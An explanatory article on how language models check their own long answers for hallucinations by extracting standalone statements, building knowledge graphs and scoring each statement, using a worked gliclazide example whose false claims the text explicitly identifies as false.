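# How language models check their own long answers by extracting statements and building knowledge graphs

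## What is a model checking when it checks its own answer?

Self-checking methods use a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) to judge an answer using only what the model learned in training, without a search engine or reference text. They aim to find hallucinations, which are fluent statements by a model that are false or made up. With a long answer, the model usually breaks the text into separate factual statements and judges them one at a time. Some methods also have it arrange the statements in a graph so that it can compare related ones.

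An invented answer about gliclazide, a diabetes drug, has most of the difficulties in it:

> Gliclazide is a sulfonylurea tablet for type 2 diabetes. It lowers blood glucose by making beta cells in the pancreas release insulin. It suits adults who cannot control their blood sugar with diet alone. Patients can take it at any time, with or without food, so it cannot push blood glucose too low if they skip a meal, as a 1991 trial in Lyon confirmed. Patients should take it with food.

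A statement is one factual assertion that a reader could check alone, and there are ten here. Seven are true. The advice to take the drug with or without food is false, and *Long-form Hallucination Detection with Self-elicitation* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses very similar advice as its example of a hallucination that could mislead patients. The claim about low blood glucose is also false, and more dangerous, because low blood glucose is a well-known side effect of the drug. The Lyon trial does not exist. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) separates errors that conflict with known facts from fabrications that nobody can verify. The trial is a fabrication, and there may be no record that contradicts it.

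Several of the ten statements concern the same things. A knowledge graph makes this overlap explicit by storing facts as entities (the points) joined by relations (the links). Its simplest entry is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "gliclazide, treats, type 2 diabetes". The statement about insulin fits a triple badly because it links the drug, blood glucose, beta cells and insulin. SelfElicit, a method by Liu and colleagues, has a model reassess each statement using a graph that it builds as it goes. To handle statements like the one about insulin, the graph uses hyperedges, which can join any number of entities, so a single link can represent a whole statement.

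In such a graph the two pieces of advice about food end up next to each other, since both connect gliclazide with food. The model can then judge how they relate. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and contradicts it if they cannot both be true. "Patients should take it with food" contradicts "patients can take it with or without food". Most pairs of statements do neither. (The prompt that Liu and colleagues use is stricter about entailment and reserves the word for sentences with identical content.)

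How often recent models make such errors depends heavily on the subject. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that the first stage of training unavoidably produces errors about facts that lack repeated support in the training data, even if the data contain no mistakes. The year and city of a clinical trial are facts of this kind. On LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics, models of the GPT-5 family reach hallucination rates as low as around 1%, according to Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*. Their own test asks harder questions about law, research, medicine and programming, and requires the model to cite a source for its factual claims. A statement fails if the source does not exist or does not support it, so a failed statement is not necessarily false. On the medical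 questions, 85.6% of the checked statements from Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, failed without web search and 29.2% failed with it.

### Why one verdict is not enough for a long answer

In the gliclazide case, the answer contains seven correct statements and three errors, so calling the whole answer true or false would be wrong about part of it.

Checking an answer one sentence at a time only partly helps, because a sentence can mix supported and unsupported statements. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) had chatbots write biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. ChatGPT's biographies had about 150 words and 35 statements, or 4.4 per sentence, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported statements.

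A single verdict on a whole answer can also do little to help locate the error. In the medical test set of Liu and colleagues, 24.6% of the answers contain an error but only 4.4% of the sentences do. A flawed answer therefore has, on average, little more than one false sentence among roughly seven, and a reader who learns only that the answer is flawed still has to find that sentence. In their biography test set, 95.7% of the answers contain an error, so a warning that something is wrong is almost always correct and tells the reader very little.

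Min and colleagues responded by scoring long texts statement by statement. For an answer y and a trusted source, which in their main study was Wikipedia, they compute

f(y) = (statements in y that the source supports) ÷ (all statements in y)

and then average f over the prompts that the model did not decline to answer. The gliclazide answer would score 0.7. With human annotators doing the checking, the chatbots of early 2023 scored 42.5% (InstructGPT), 58.3% (ChatGPT) and 71.5% (PerplexityAI, which searched the web).

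The score depends on three assumptions: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a statement, every statement matters equally, and the source does not conflict with itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, restates them. For medicine, equal weighting looks like the weak assumption, since "gliclazide is a tablet" counts as much as the claim that it cannot cause low blood glucose. Omissions also don't lower the score. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never mentions how she got back into the line of succession.

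Another problem with long answers is that their sentences depend on each other. In all three systems that Min and colleagues studied, statements late in the biography were wrong more often than early ones, and *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) reports a similar pattern in long summaries. Min and colleagues suggest that earlier errors may spread to later statements. This pattern alone does not prove that, because they also suggest another explanation, which is that biographies open with facts like nationality and profession that appear often in training data.

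Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) give more direct evidence in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number. It is, but GPT-4 answered no and then justified the answer by stating that 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is 9685). In a separate session, GPT-4 correctly denied that 13 is a factor of 9677. So it produced the false factorization because it was continuing a text that already contained a wrong "no", not because it was unable to recognize the error. In the same way, the claim about skipped meals in the gliclazide answer follows from the false advice about food, and the Lyon trial then appears as support for both.

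It is hard to decide whether a model should see the original text when it checks statements extracted from it. Liu and colleagues object that judging statements in isolation ignores the relations between them. But a model that sees the text may have the same bias toward agreement that produced the error.

### Three comparisons that all get called consistency

Researchers use "consistency" for at least three different comparisons. Each checks some of the model's output against other output from the same model, without checking either against the facts.

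Comparing the statements within a single answer can reveal contradictions without any medical knowledge. The two pieces of advice about food cannot both be true, so at least one is false, but the comparison doesn't show which. It also misses false statements that are consistent with each other, such as the advice about food and the claim about skipped meals. Because of snowballing, agreement within an answer is weak evidence of truth at best. GPT-4's factorization of 9677 agreed with its verdict because the verdict led GPT-4 to produce it.

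A model can also compare its answer with sampled answers, which are further answers it generates to the same question with some randomness. Maginative, a technology news site, describes how researchers asked a chatbot for the birthday of Adam Kalai, an OpenAI scientist who studies hallucination, and got three different dates. A reader who doesn't know Kalai's birthday can still tell that at least two of the dates are wrong, and in fact all three were. If the chatbot had repeated one wrong date three times, the comparison would have missed the error, which is a serious limit on the method. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They scored factuality and consistency separately because a chatbot that gives the same outdated figure every day would do well only on consistency.

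The remaining option is to take a statement out of the answer and ask the model directly whether it is true. This approach goes back largely to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its own answer and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. They call the probability that the model assigned to option A "P(True)". With their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than the model's answers in general.

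Kadavath and colleagues also found that without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and tended to sit near 50%. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. The researchers suspect that a model's own answers lie close to the boundary of what it treats as valid, or that it is overconfident about them. Showing the model five of its sampled answers before asking about one of them helped a good deal on short questions, but less on long solutions to programming and math problems.

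Kadavath and colleagues stress that P(True) is about the world, specifically whether people would accept an answer as correct. The model is not being asked to report how it produced the answer, and it generally cannot tell whether it wrote the text it is given. So a model that checks its own answer this way is comparing a statement with its own estimate of what is true, and the check can only be as good as that estimate.

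In 2023, Zhang and colleagues collected the false claims that models had made to justify wrong answers about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections, then asked the same model about each claim in a new session. ChatGPT identified 67% of its false claims as wrong, and GPT-4 identified 87%. But when Min and colleagues, also in 2023, had ChatGPT judge statements from biographies it had written, with no source to consult, it rated 90.1% of them true, while human judges rated 58.3% true.

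The gap is probably due to the kind of error. Zhang and colleagues designed questions so that wrong answers would rest on easily verified claims, so the model usually had the facts it needed but had failed to use them. With an obscure person's biography, the model often never had the facts, and asking it again cannot supply them.

### Why check without looking anything up

Retrieval (fetching documents and comparing statements with them) brings in outside evidence. In the biography test, retrieved Wikipedia passages lowered ChatGPT's estimate from 90.1% to 65.1%, much closer to the human figure.

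Liu and colleagues' reason is that methods that depend on external databases fail where no suitable database exists. Checking by hand also takes a lot of effort. Two postgraduate students working for Fan and colleagues needed around ten hours to extract and check a little over 120 statements from ten answers, because they had to understand the cited papers first. An automated judge is much cheaper, with search fees of about 11 cents for the same ten answers plus the cost of running the model. But it may go through five rounds of searching for a single statement, which is a lot of work for an answer that a user wants immediately.

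Retrieval also makes mistakes. Fan and colleagues point out that a common search-based checker reads only the snippets on a results page, so it can reject a true statement whose evidence is deep in a document. Their own judge reads full texts, and it agreed with the human annotators on whether a source supports a statement 87.9% of the time, while the two humans agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. These limits don't make self-checking more accurate than retrieval, but self-checking is always available and can expose some errors, such as wrong factors of 9677, without outside evidence.

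### How to score a check

Suppose a self-check gives each of the ten gliclazide statements a hallucination score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means a higher estimated chance that the statement is false. The scores below are invented.

| Statement | In fact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Patients can take it with or without food | False | 0.80 |
| Patients should take it with food | True | 0.70 |
| It cannot push blood glucose too low | False | 0.60 |
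| It suits adults whose blood sugar diet alone cannot control | True | 0.55 |
| A 1991 trial in Lyon confirmed this | False | 0.30 |
| It belongs to the sulfonylureas | True | 0.25 |
| It stimulates beta cells to release insulin | True | 0.20 |
| It lowers blood glucose | True | 0.15 |
| It treats type 2 diabetes | True | 0.10 |
| It is a tablet | True | 0.05 |

If the check flags everything above 0.5, it flags four statements, and two of those are false. Precision is the share of flagged statements that really are false, here 2/4 or 0.50. Recall is the share of false statements that the check flags, here 2/3 or 0.67. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.57. Lowering the threshold to 0.28 brings in the Lyon trial: recall rises to 1, precision to 0.60 and F1 to 0.75, though the scores themselves have not changed. (Min and colleagues also use the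 word precision, but for the share of an answer's statements that are supported. That describes the answer, while precision here describes the check.)

AUROC doesn't require a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen false statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. Three false and seven true statements make 21 pairs. The false statement at 0.80 scores higher than all seven true ones, the one at 0.60 scores higher than six, and the one at 0.30 scores higher than five, so the AUROC is 18/21, or 0.86. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it at 0.86, even though each score, read as a probability, would be half as large.

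F1 scores need particular care when compared across datasets, because they depend on the share of sentences that are false. A check that flags every sentence gets an F1 of about 0.08 on the medical test set, where 4.4% of sentences are false, and 0.70 on the biography test set, where 54.2% are false. Its AUROC is 0.5 on both. But even a good AUROC does not establish that a check is detecting falsehood. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that hallucinated answers tend to be longer than correct ones, and that simple length statistics often match or beat more sophisticated detectors.

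## How is a long answer turned into statements and relations?

The scoring example above started from a finished list of ten statements. A self-check first has to produce such a list, usually by prompting a language model. If the list leaves out a false assertion, no later judgment can catch it.

### From sentences to statements that stand alone

The first step is to drop sentences that assert nothing checkable, such as opinions and repetitions of the user's question. For their medical data, Liu and colleagues have the model classify each sentence as medical knowledge, a particular patient's condition, lifestyle, or other. On their other test sets, they check every sentence. There is often little to remove. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), a collection of ChatGPT answers with human annotations, 277 of 311 sentences (89%) were worth checking.

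Next, the model names the entities. Liu and colleagues put this step before the model writes any statements because they want it to leave less out. In the same prompt, they then ask for every piece of knowledge about those entities, in words that a reader could understand without the original sentence. In the gliclazide answer, for example, "It lowers blood glucose" becomes "Gliclazide lowers blood glucose". If the model can't do this, it returns the original sentence unchanged.

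A statement can still be ambiguous after its pronouns are replaced with names. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, describe a biography of Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, that credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Evidence about another person with the same name could appear to confirm the statement "Ann Jansson won a medal". Calling her "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" makes clear who is meant. Adding her birth date and club would give the checker unnecessary details to confirm.

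Gunjal and Durrett therefore want each statement to identify its subject uniquely with as little added detail as possible. Among the rewrites that preserve the meaning, they prefer the one that the most documents would fully support. In their method, GPT-4 Turbo first uses what it learned in training to check whether several entities share the same name. If so, it picks a kind of detail that distinguishes them, such as profession or birth year, and adds that detail to the statement.

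The test used 726 statements from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on a document about the right person. Accuracy was 68.7% for bare statements and between 73.4% and 76.2% with three methods of restoring context. For unsupported statements, which a check is meant to catch, accuracy was only 22.4% when they were bare and 38.8% with the best method.

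Restoring context can also make a checker reject a correct claim. In a separate test on 812 claims, Gunjal and Durrett estimate that between 1.7% and 9.6% of rewrites added too much context, depending on the prompt. One rewrite of "The album was released in 2018" also called the album a compilation. If the date is right but the description lacks support, the checker rejects the whole sentence.

In a self-check, the model has no documents to mix up, but it still has to work out which Ann Jansson a statement is about, and any description added to the statement can itself be false. For example, "A 1991 trial in Lyon confirmed this" can't be checked alone because "this" is undefined. The standalone version ends with "that gliclazide cannot push blood glucose too low if patients skip a meal", so it contains the false claim about the drug as well as the invented trial, and a model that rejects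 it may be rejecting either one.

### One sentence in four formats

Some methods extract only plain statements, while others convert those statements into graph entries. For example, the sentence "Marie Curie received the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics jointly with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel" can be handled either way.

| Format | The sentence in that format | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | The sentence as it stands | Explicit links to other statements about the same people or prize |
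| Triples | (Marie Curie, received, Nobel Prize in Physics); (Marie Curie, received prize in, 1903); (Marie Curie, shared prize with, Pierre Curie); (Marie Curie, shared prize with, Henri Becquerel) | The fact that the year and the co-winners belong to this particular prize |
| Hyperedge | One link, labeled with the sentence, that joins Marie Curie, Pierre Curie, Henri Becquerel, the prize and 1903 | The role of each entity, unless something reads the label |
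| Triple with qualifiers | (Marie Curie, received, Nobel Prize in Physics), with year: 1903, jointly with: Pierre Curie, jointly with: Henri Becquerel | The equal standing of the three winners |

The information lost in the triples can hide an error completely. Marie Curie also received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, in 1911. An answer that gives her "the 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics" is wrong, but it would yield the triples (Marie Curie, received, Nobel Prize in Physics) and (Marie Curie, received prize in, 1911), both of which are true.

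Triples can lose details of the sentence they came from. *FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) lists the triples its method extracted from a generated biography of the Bosnian footballer Kenan Hasagić. According to one sentence in the biography, he made over 200 appearances for the club Željezničar and won the league title in 2008 and the cup in 2009. The triples record that he appeared for the club, that the club won a league title and a cup, and that it had championship years of 2008 and 2009. They omit the number of appearances and don't link each trophy to its year, so an answer with the two years swapped would have produced the same triples.

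A hyperedge avoids this because it keeps the full wording, but the graph's structure then records only that certain entities occur together. A sentence in which Becquerel congratulates the Curies on their 1903 prize would join the same five points, and a model would have to read both labels to tell them apart. The original sentence also still contains several assertions, which all share one verdict if the sentence becomes a single link.

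In *Hallucination Detection in Long-Form Text Generated by LLMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use triples with qualifiers. They prompt the model to avoid pronouns, build relations around verbs, and attach details such as time, place, role and purpose to the triple they belong to. They then use a second prompt to have the model compare the triples with the original text and repair them.

This format keeps the year attached to the prize, but the extractor must choose one main subject. When Li and colleagues compare two answers, they match facts only if the subjects are the same. A second answer containing "Pierre Curie received the prize jointly with Marie Curie" would therefore not match the first, although the two are consistent.

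Removing the qualifiers lowered sentence-level F1 from 72.4% to 58.2% on their own test set of long texts. This suggests that the details in the qualifiers matter. However, the matching rule also requires two facts to share a type of qualifier, so removing qualifiers may have damaged the matching as well.

### How FactSelfCheck reuses one vocabulary

Methods that compare an answer with sampled answers must also handle differences in wording. One graph may contain "Marie Curie" and another "Maria Skłodowska-Curie", or one may use "received" where another uses "won". A program that looks for identical triples would find no match. The usual remedy is entity alignment, a separate step that identifies which names in two graphs refer to the same thing.

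Sawczyn and colleagues avoid that step by fixing the vocabulary in advance. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. The model reads the whole answer and lists its entities.
2. It reads the answer again, together with that list, and lists the types of relation between the entities.
3. For each sentence, it writes triples using the two lists. It also sees the full answer, so that it can resolve pronouns.
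4. The program adds to the lists any new entities and relations that appeared in those triples.
5. For each sampled answer, the model writes triples using the extended lists.

Because every graph uses the same names, a program can compare text to check whether a triple from the first answer also occurs in a sampled answer. The fourth step exists because the models kept writing triples with entities and relations that weren't on the lists, even when the prompt prohibited this. Adding the new terms improved the results.

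The procedure needs two calls to the model for the lists, plus one for each sentence and one for each sampled answer. An answer of eight sentences with 20 sampled answers therefore takes 30 calls. On biographies, the procedure produced an average of 3.24 triples per sentence and none for 1.15% of the sentences. On a more varied set of answers, it produced none for 6.08% of the sentences. Sawczyn and colleagues give sentences without triples a neutral score of 0.5.

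The shared vocabulary could make an error look confirmed. Suppose the first answer gives a wrong birth date and a sampled answer gives the right one. The right date is not on the list, so the model has to add it, leave it out, or replace it with the wrong date from the list. How often the model makes this replacement is unknown, because Sawczyn and colleagues had no human annotations for the intermediate steps and could only report counts like those above.

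### Errors that later steps cannot repair

The simplest extraction error is to leave something out. The biography of Hasagić also claims that he started his career at Željezničar, his hometown club, but according to Wikipedia he started at FK Rudar. The extractor turned the sentence into a triple that gives Željezničar as his *current* club, so the false claim about where he started was lost.

Extractors can also write things that the answer does not contain. Liu and colleagues print a sample from their medical data in which GPT-4 split an answer about gliclazide into statements. One of them reads "The action process of Glargine is not affected by food intake." Glargine is a type of insulin and appears nowhere in the answer. (GPT-4 also translated the data from Chinese, so the slip could have happened at either step.)

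The same sample shows how splitting a sentence can lose its logic. The original sentence says that patients can take the drug regardless of meals "mainly because" it stimulates beta cells and food does not affect this process. The data set marks that sentence as false. GPT-4 split it into one statement about beta cells and one about food, dropping the "because", and the data set marks both as true. A check that judged every statement as labeled would therefore pass a false sentence. Splitting can also drop a condition. "Gliclazide cannot push blood glucose too low" is broader than the original, which adds "if they skip a meal".

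In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) examined cases in which a checker judged a text correctly when it was whole but incorrectly after it was split. They found missing context, vague wording, needless fragments and changed meanings. Which errors are most common depends on the prompt. The splitting prompt of Min and colleagues, which aims for the smallest possible facts, turned a passage about the Sukhoi Su-57 fighter jet into fragments such as "One factor is its performance in combat situations." A prompt called VeriScore, which extracts only verifiable claims, dropped the sentence about those factors.

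Hu and colleagues then had a model review each split for these errors and rewrite it. On a set of ChatGPT answers about world knowledge, this raised balanced accuracy from 57.9% to 67.0% for splits made with the prompt of Min and colleagues. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on supported texts and the accuracy on unsupported texts, so guessing gives 50%. The same checker reached 65.3% on the answers without any splitting, so most of the improvement only recovered accuracy that splitting had lost.

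The most serious extraction error in self-checking is silent correction, where the extractor replaces a false claim with a true one. For example, it might turn "patients can take gliclazide with or without food" into "patients should take gliclazide with food". The check then correctly judges the new statement to be true, and the false advice stays in the answer. Self-checking may be especially prone to this because a model can only catch an error if it has learned the right fact, and it can then also insert that fact during extraction, before the check.

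*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) uses a "copy-faithful" prompt. It tells the extractor to take each claim exactly as written, "even if it appears implausible, incorrect, or contradictory", and not to use outside knowledge or fix, rephrase or interpret anything. The system checks statements against a source document, but the prompt would work equally well in a self-check.

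They did not test the prompt separately, so there is no figure for how many silent corrections it prevents. The prompt also requires statements to be both exact copies and standalone sentences, which is impossible for a sentence with a pronoun. Oukelmoun and colleagues say the main bottleneck of their system is pronouns separated from the nouns they refer to, which lead to false reports of contradiction. They also cap the list at ten statements for any answer of three sentences or more. The gliclazide answer would just fit, but the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues studied, with about 35 statements each, would lose more than two thirds of their content before any check began.

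A second pass over the extracted facts, like the one Li and colleagues use, may not solve the problem. The example in their repair prompt includes a triple that places Microsoft's headquarters in "Redmond, China". A model could fix that by rereading the text or by drawing on its training, but only rereading is safe when the text itself is wrong.

Better extractors help. In a test on 50 texts, Li and colleagues changed only the model that extracts the facts, and accuracy rose from 63.0% with an 8-billion-parameter model to 70.3% with a 235-billion-parameter model. These numbers are useful only for comparing extractors, because 91% of the sentences in the full test set are false, and flagging every sentence as false would probably score higher than both.

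### How finely should the extractor split?

Researchers don't agree on how much a statement should contain. Gunjal and Durrett cite earlier work in which different splitting methods produced between 20.2 and 32.9 statements per biography. ChatGPT and human annotators agreed more closely in *Factcheck-Bench*, where they divided 211 of 277 sentences into the same number of statements. ChatGPT produced more statements than the annotators for 48 sentences and fewer for 18.

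Splitting a large statement into smaller ones can expose an error that a checker would otherwise miss. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how a checker can accept a claim with three parts when the evidence strongly supports two of them and contradicts the third. In one example, about the degeneration of certain neurons, the checker reached the right verdict only when the part about the direction of degeneration was checked separately. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports the same pattern in its error analysis, where claims that the model had failed to split were accepted on partial evidence.

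Yet finer splitting often makes the final verdict less accurate. Hu and colleagues compared three splitting prompts with no splitting, using three checkers, listed here from weakest to strongest: AlignScore, MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent.

| Checker and texts | No splitting | VeriScore prompt | WiCE prompt | Prompt of Min and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
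| AlignScore, short Wikipedia claims | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| MiniCheck, short Wikipedia claims | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| MiniCheck, ChatGPT answers | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ChatGPT answers | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

The last column has the finest splits, with 3.9 statements per Wikipedia claim and 8.7 per ChatGPT answer. The weakest checker performs best with these splits, while the other two perform worst.

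Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Let A(k) be the accuracy of a checker on a text of complexity k. Splitting lowers the complexity from k₀ to k₁, which makes each judgment easier, but it also adds errors from the splitting itself and from searching for evidence once per statement. If e is the search error for the unsplit text and E is the combined error after splitting, the benefit is

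A(k₁) × (1 − E) − A(k₀) × (1 − e)

Strong checkers gain less, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose e is 0.05 and E is 0.20. A weak checker that is right 70% of the time on whole texts and 90% on simple statements rises from 0.665 to 0.72. A strong one that is right 88% and 93% of the time falls from 0.836 to 0.744, because easier questions improve its accuracy only slightly. Hu and colleagues did not measure the error terms separately, so the formula explains the pattern but cannot predict when the benefit of easier questions outweighs the added error.

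They tested the pattern more directly by combining one to nine sentences from Bing Chat answers and telling GPT-4o to split each combination into an exact number of statements. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine statements. For combinations of nine sentences, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six statements, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. At every length, F1 was highest with no more than one statement per sentence on average, far fewer than the 4.4 that Min and colleagues found in ChatGPT's biographies.

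Other studies agree that splitting helps only in some cases. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the checker of that name, found that splitting claims into two to four facts barely changed GPT-4's results but made checking two to four times as expensive. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting raised F1 by about 0.06 when each statement came with its own matching evidence, but by almost nothing when every statement came with the same evidence for the whole claim. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) argues against any fixed rule for splitting, since some sentences contain many more facts than others.

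All of these studies compare statements with documents, and most of them ask for one verdict on a whole text. A self-check does no searching, so it avoids errors from that step, and splitting an answer into statements still helps to locate an error even if it doesn't improve the overall verdict. But the number of statements matters when a method combines their scores. Liu and colleagues give each sentence the highest hallucination score of any statement in it, and each answer the highest score of any sentence, so every additional statement is another chance for a false alarm. If every true statement had an independent 5% chance of a high score, an entirely correct answer would trigger a false alarm 40% of the time with ten statements and 83% with 35.

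## How does a model reassess each statement with a graph it builds itself?

Once an answer has been split into statements, the simplest self-check is to ask a model whether any of them contradict each other. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain, Malin and colleagues, 2026) does this for replies from mental health chatbots. This check needs no graph, but it can't detect an invented fact unless something else in the answer contradicts it. SelfElicit (Liu and colleagues) prompts the model to judge whether each statement is true and stores the model's explanations in a graph, where they can help it judge later statements.

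### Two prompts that look for contradictions

Hussain and colleagues first prompt the model to extract between 5 and 15 factual statements from a reply and note the entities, numbers and causal claims in each. They then prompt it to look for contradictions in this list, such as conflicting dates, quantities or causes. For each contradiction, the model names the two statements, explains the conflict and rates its severity. The researchers turn the result into a score from 1 to 10 and feed it, along with other scores, into a classifier they trained on human labels.

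In the gliclazide answer, this check should find that "with or without food" conflicts with "with food". It would probably miss the invented Lyon trial, because no other statement in the answer contradicts it. Hussain and colleagues give a similar example, in which a user asks which medication doctors commonly prescribe for anxiety. The chatbot names "Anxiolyze-500" and adds that over 80% of psychiatrists recommend it as a first-line treatment. The drug doesn't exist and the percentage is made up, but the two claims don't contradict each other, because a model that invents a drug usually goes on to describe it as if it were real.

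Hussain and colleagues also measured how much worse their classifier performed when they removed each score in turn. The contradiction score was not among the five most important in any of their four tests. This is only weak evidence about factual answers, since many errors in counseling replies, such as one chatbot's claim to be a licensed professional, have little to do with contradictions.

Looking for contradictory pairs can also miss contradictions among three or more statements. Suppose an answer says that each tablet contains 30 mg, that patients take one tablet a day, and that the daily dose is 60 mg. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three cannot. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* that larger sets can also be contradictory even when every pair in them is compatible.

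A model given the whole list at once could in principle catch such cases, but models are often bad at locating the conflict. He and colleagues gave models about 30 claims and asked for the largest subset that could all be true. On a test set with subtle contradictions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 62% of the claims it should have kept. A program that used the same model to find small conflicting groups, then removed just enough claims to break each conflict, kept 96%. On a second test set, with simpler conflicts, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 98% without the program.

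None of this would catch Anxiolyze-500, because that requires checking whether the drug exists. Hussain and colleagues use a separate prompt for that. They emphasize that the resulting fabrication score, used alone, had a higher F1 than a general hallucination score (0.58 against 0.48). But its AUROC was 0.52, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.64 for the general score.

### SelfElicit step by step

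SelfElicit also asks the model whether each statement is true, one statement at a time. After each judgment, the model writes an explanation, called a reflection. Liu and colleagues expect writing the reflection to bring out knowledge that the model did not use in its original answer and that will help it judge later statements.

The procedure runs as follows:

1. The model extracts the entities and statements from the answer. The graph starts with all the entities and no links.
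2. For the current statement, a program finds which of these entities it mentions, by matching text.
3. The program retrieves stored reflections about those entities.
4. The model reads the retrieved reflections and the statement, chooses True, False or Not Sure, and explains its choice.
5. The program computes a hallucination score from the probabilities of the first token (word or word fragment) of the reply.
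6. It splits the explanation into sentences and uses hand-written rules to discard those without factual content. Each remaining sentence becomes a new link that joins the entities it mentions.
7. If a stored link joins exactly the same entities, the model decides whether the two sentences have the same content, contradict each other, or neither.
8. If the content is the same, the new sentence replaces the old one. If the sentences contradict each other, the model chooses the more accurate one. Otherwise the graph keeps both.
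9. The program moves on to the next statement, with the updated graph.

(Anyone who implements this should follow the description and not the printed pseudocode, which, taken literally, deletes every stored link that a new one doesn't match.)

Step 3 determines what the model sees. Let Vᵢ be the set of entities in statement i, and let Eᵢ₋₁ be the links stored before the model judges it. With the settings that Liu and colleagues chose, the context is

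Cᵢ = all links e in Eᵢ₋₁ whose entities all belong to Vᵢ and number from one to three

The program finds these links by looking up every combination of one, two or three entities in the statement. For example, the statement that gliclazide lowers blood glucose by making beta cells release insulin contains four entities: gliclazide, blood glucose, beta cells and insulin. The program makes 14 queries for it, covering 4 single entities, 6 pairs and 4 triplets. These are simple searches of the graph, and the model still judges the statement only once.

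The match must be exact, which excludes some useful reflections. A reflection that joins gliclazide and food won't appear when the model judges the statement about insulin, because that statement doesn't mention food. A reflection that joins all four entities won't appear either, because the program stops at combinations of three. Liu and colleagues set this limit because larger combinations rarely matched anything. They also tried a looser rule that accepts links with additional entities, but it made little difference at these settings.

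Text matching can also fail when one sentence calls a particle in the blood "Lp(a)" and another calls it "lipoprotein(a)". A sentence that refers to the drug only as "it" may match no entity, and then the program can never retrieve that sentence.

### From a verdict to a score

For step 5, Liu and colleagues say only that they normalize the model's output for False. The usual way to do this is to divide by the total for the three options:

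pᵢ = P(False) ÷ (P(True) + P(False) + P(Not Sure))

Suppose the model gives True a probability of 0.20, False 0.60 and Not Sure 0.10, with the remaining 0.10 on other tokens. The hallucination score is then 0.60 ÷ 0.90, or 0.67.

With this formula, a high probability for Not Sure can lower the score. If the model assigns 0.10 to True, 0.30 to False and 0.60 to Not Sure, the score is only 0.30, even though False gets three times the probability of True. This could easily happen with a fabrication like the Lyon trial. The model's training data contains no mention of the trial, but also no denial that it took place, so Not Sure is a reasonable answer.

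The final step combines the scores by taking the highest one at each level:

sentence score = max(scores of its statements)
answer score = max(scores of its sentences)

To turn these scores into verdicts, Liu and colleagues use a separate set of labeled answers to choose one threshold for sentences and another for whole answers.

### A blood value that needed a normal range

Liu and colleagues give an example statement about Lp(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle that raises the risk of heart disease at high levels. According to the statement, a drop from 800 to 600 could be considered more or less normal, given certain lifestyle factors.

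Without any context, the model chose True. Its explanation only paraphrased the statement and added that it seemed to suggest a reasonable range, without mentioning what a normal value would be.

With SelfElicit, the context included a reflection from an earlier statement, which gave the expected range for Lp(a) as 10 to 125 nanomoles per liter. The model now chose False and explained that 800 is far outside this range. It added that high Lp(a) is a risk factor for cardiovascular problems because it can form plaques in arteries. The program could store this new information for later statements.

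The example shows how the method is supposed to work. To judge the statement, the model has to recall the normal range and compare 800 with it, and the earlier reflection had already supplied the range. SelfElicit uses no outside information, so the model must have learned the range in training, but it failed to use the range when given the statement alone.

However, this comparison may not be valid, because the statement gives no unit for 800, while the range is in nanomoles per liter. Laboratories also report Lp(a) by mass, and the same number would then mean a different concentration. The model compared the two numbers directly without accounting for the missing unit, and a later statement could rely on the same assumption that the units match.

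### A false reflection about two psoriasis drugs

In a second example, the model itself made an error by choosing False for the true statement "Dermovate and Daivonex are used for treating psoriasis vulgaris." It explained that neither is a recognized or well-known treatment. Liu and colleagues attribute the error to the trade names, which probably appear less often in training data than the names of the active ingredients.

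The rest of the explanation supports this account. The model then wrote that psoriasis typically responds to treatments such as topical corticosteroids and vitamin D analogs. Dermovate is a topical corticosteroid and Daivonex is a vitamin D analog, so the model identified both types of drug as effective but failed to connect them with these brand names.

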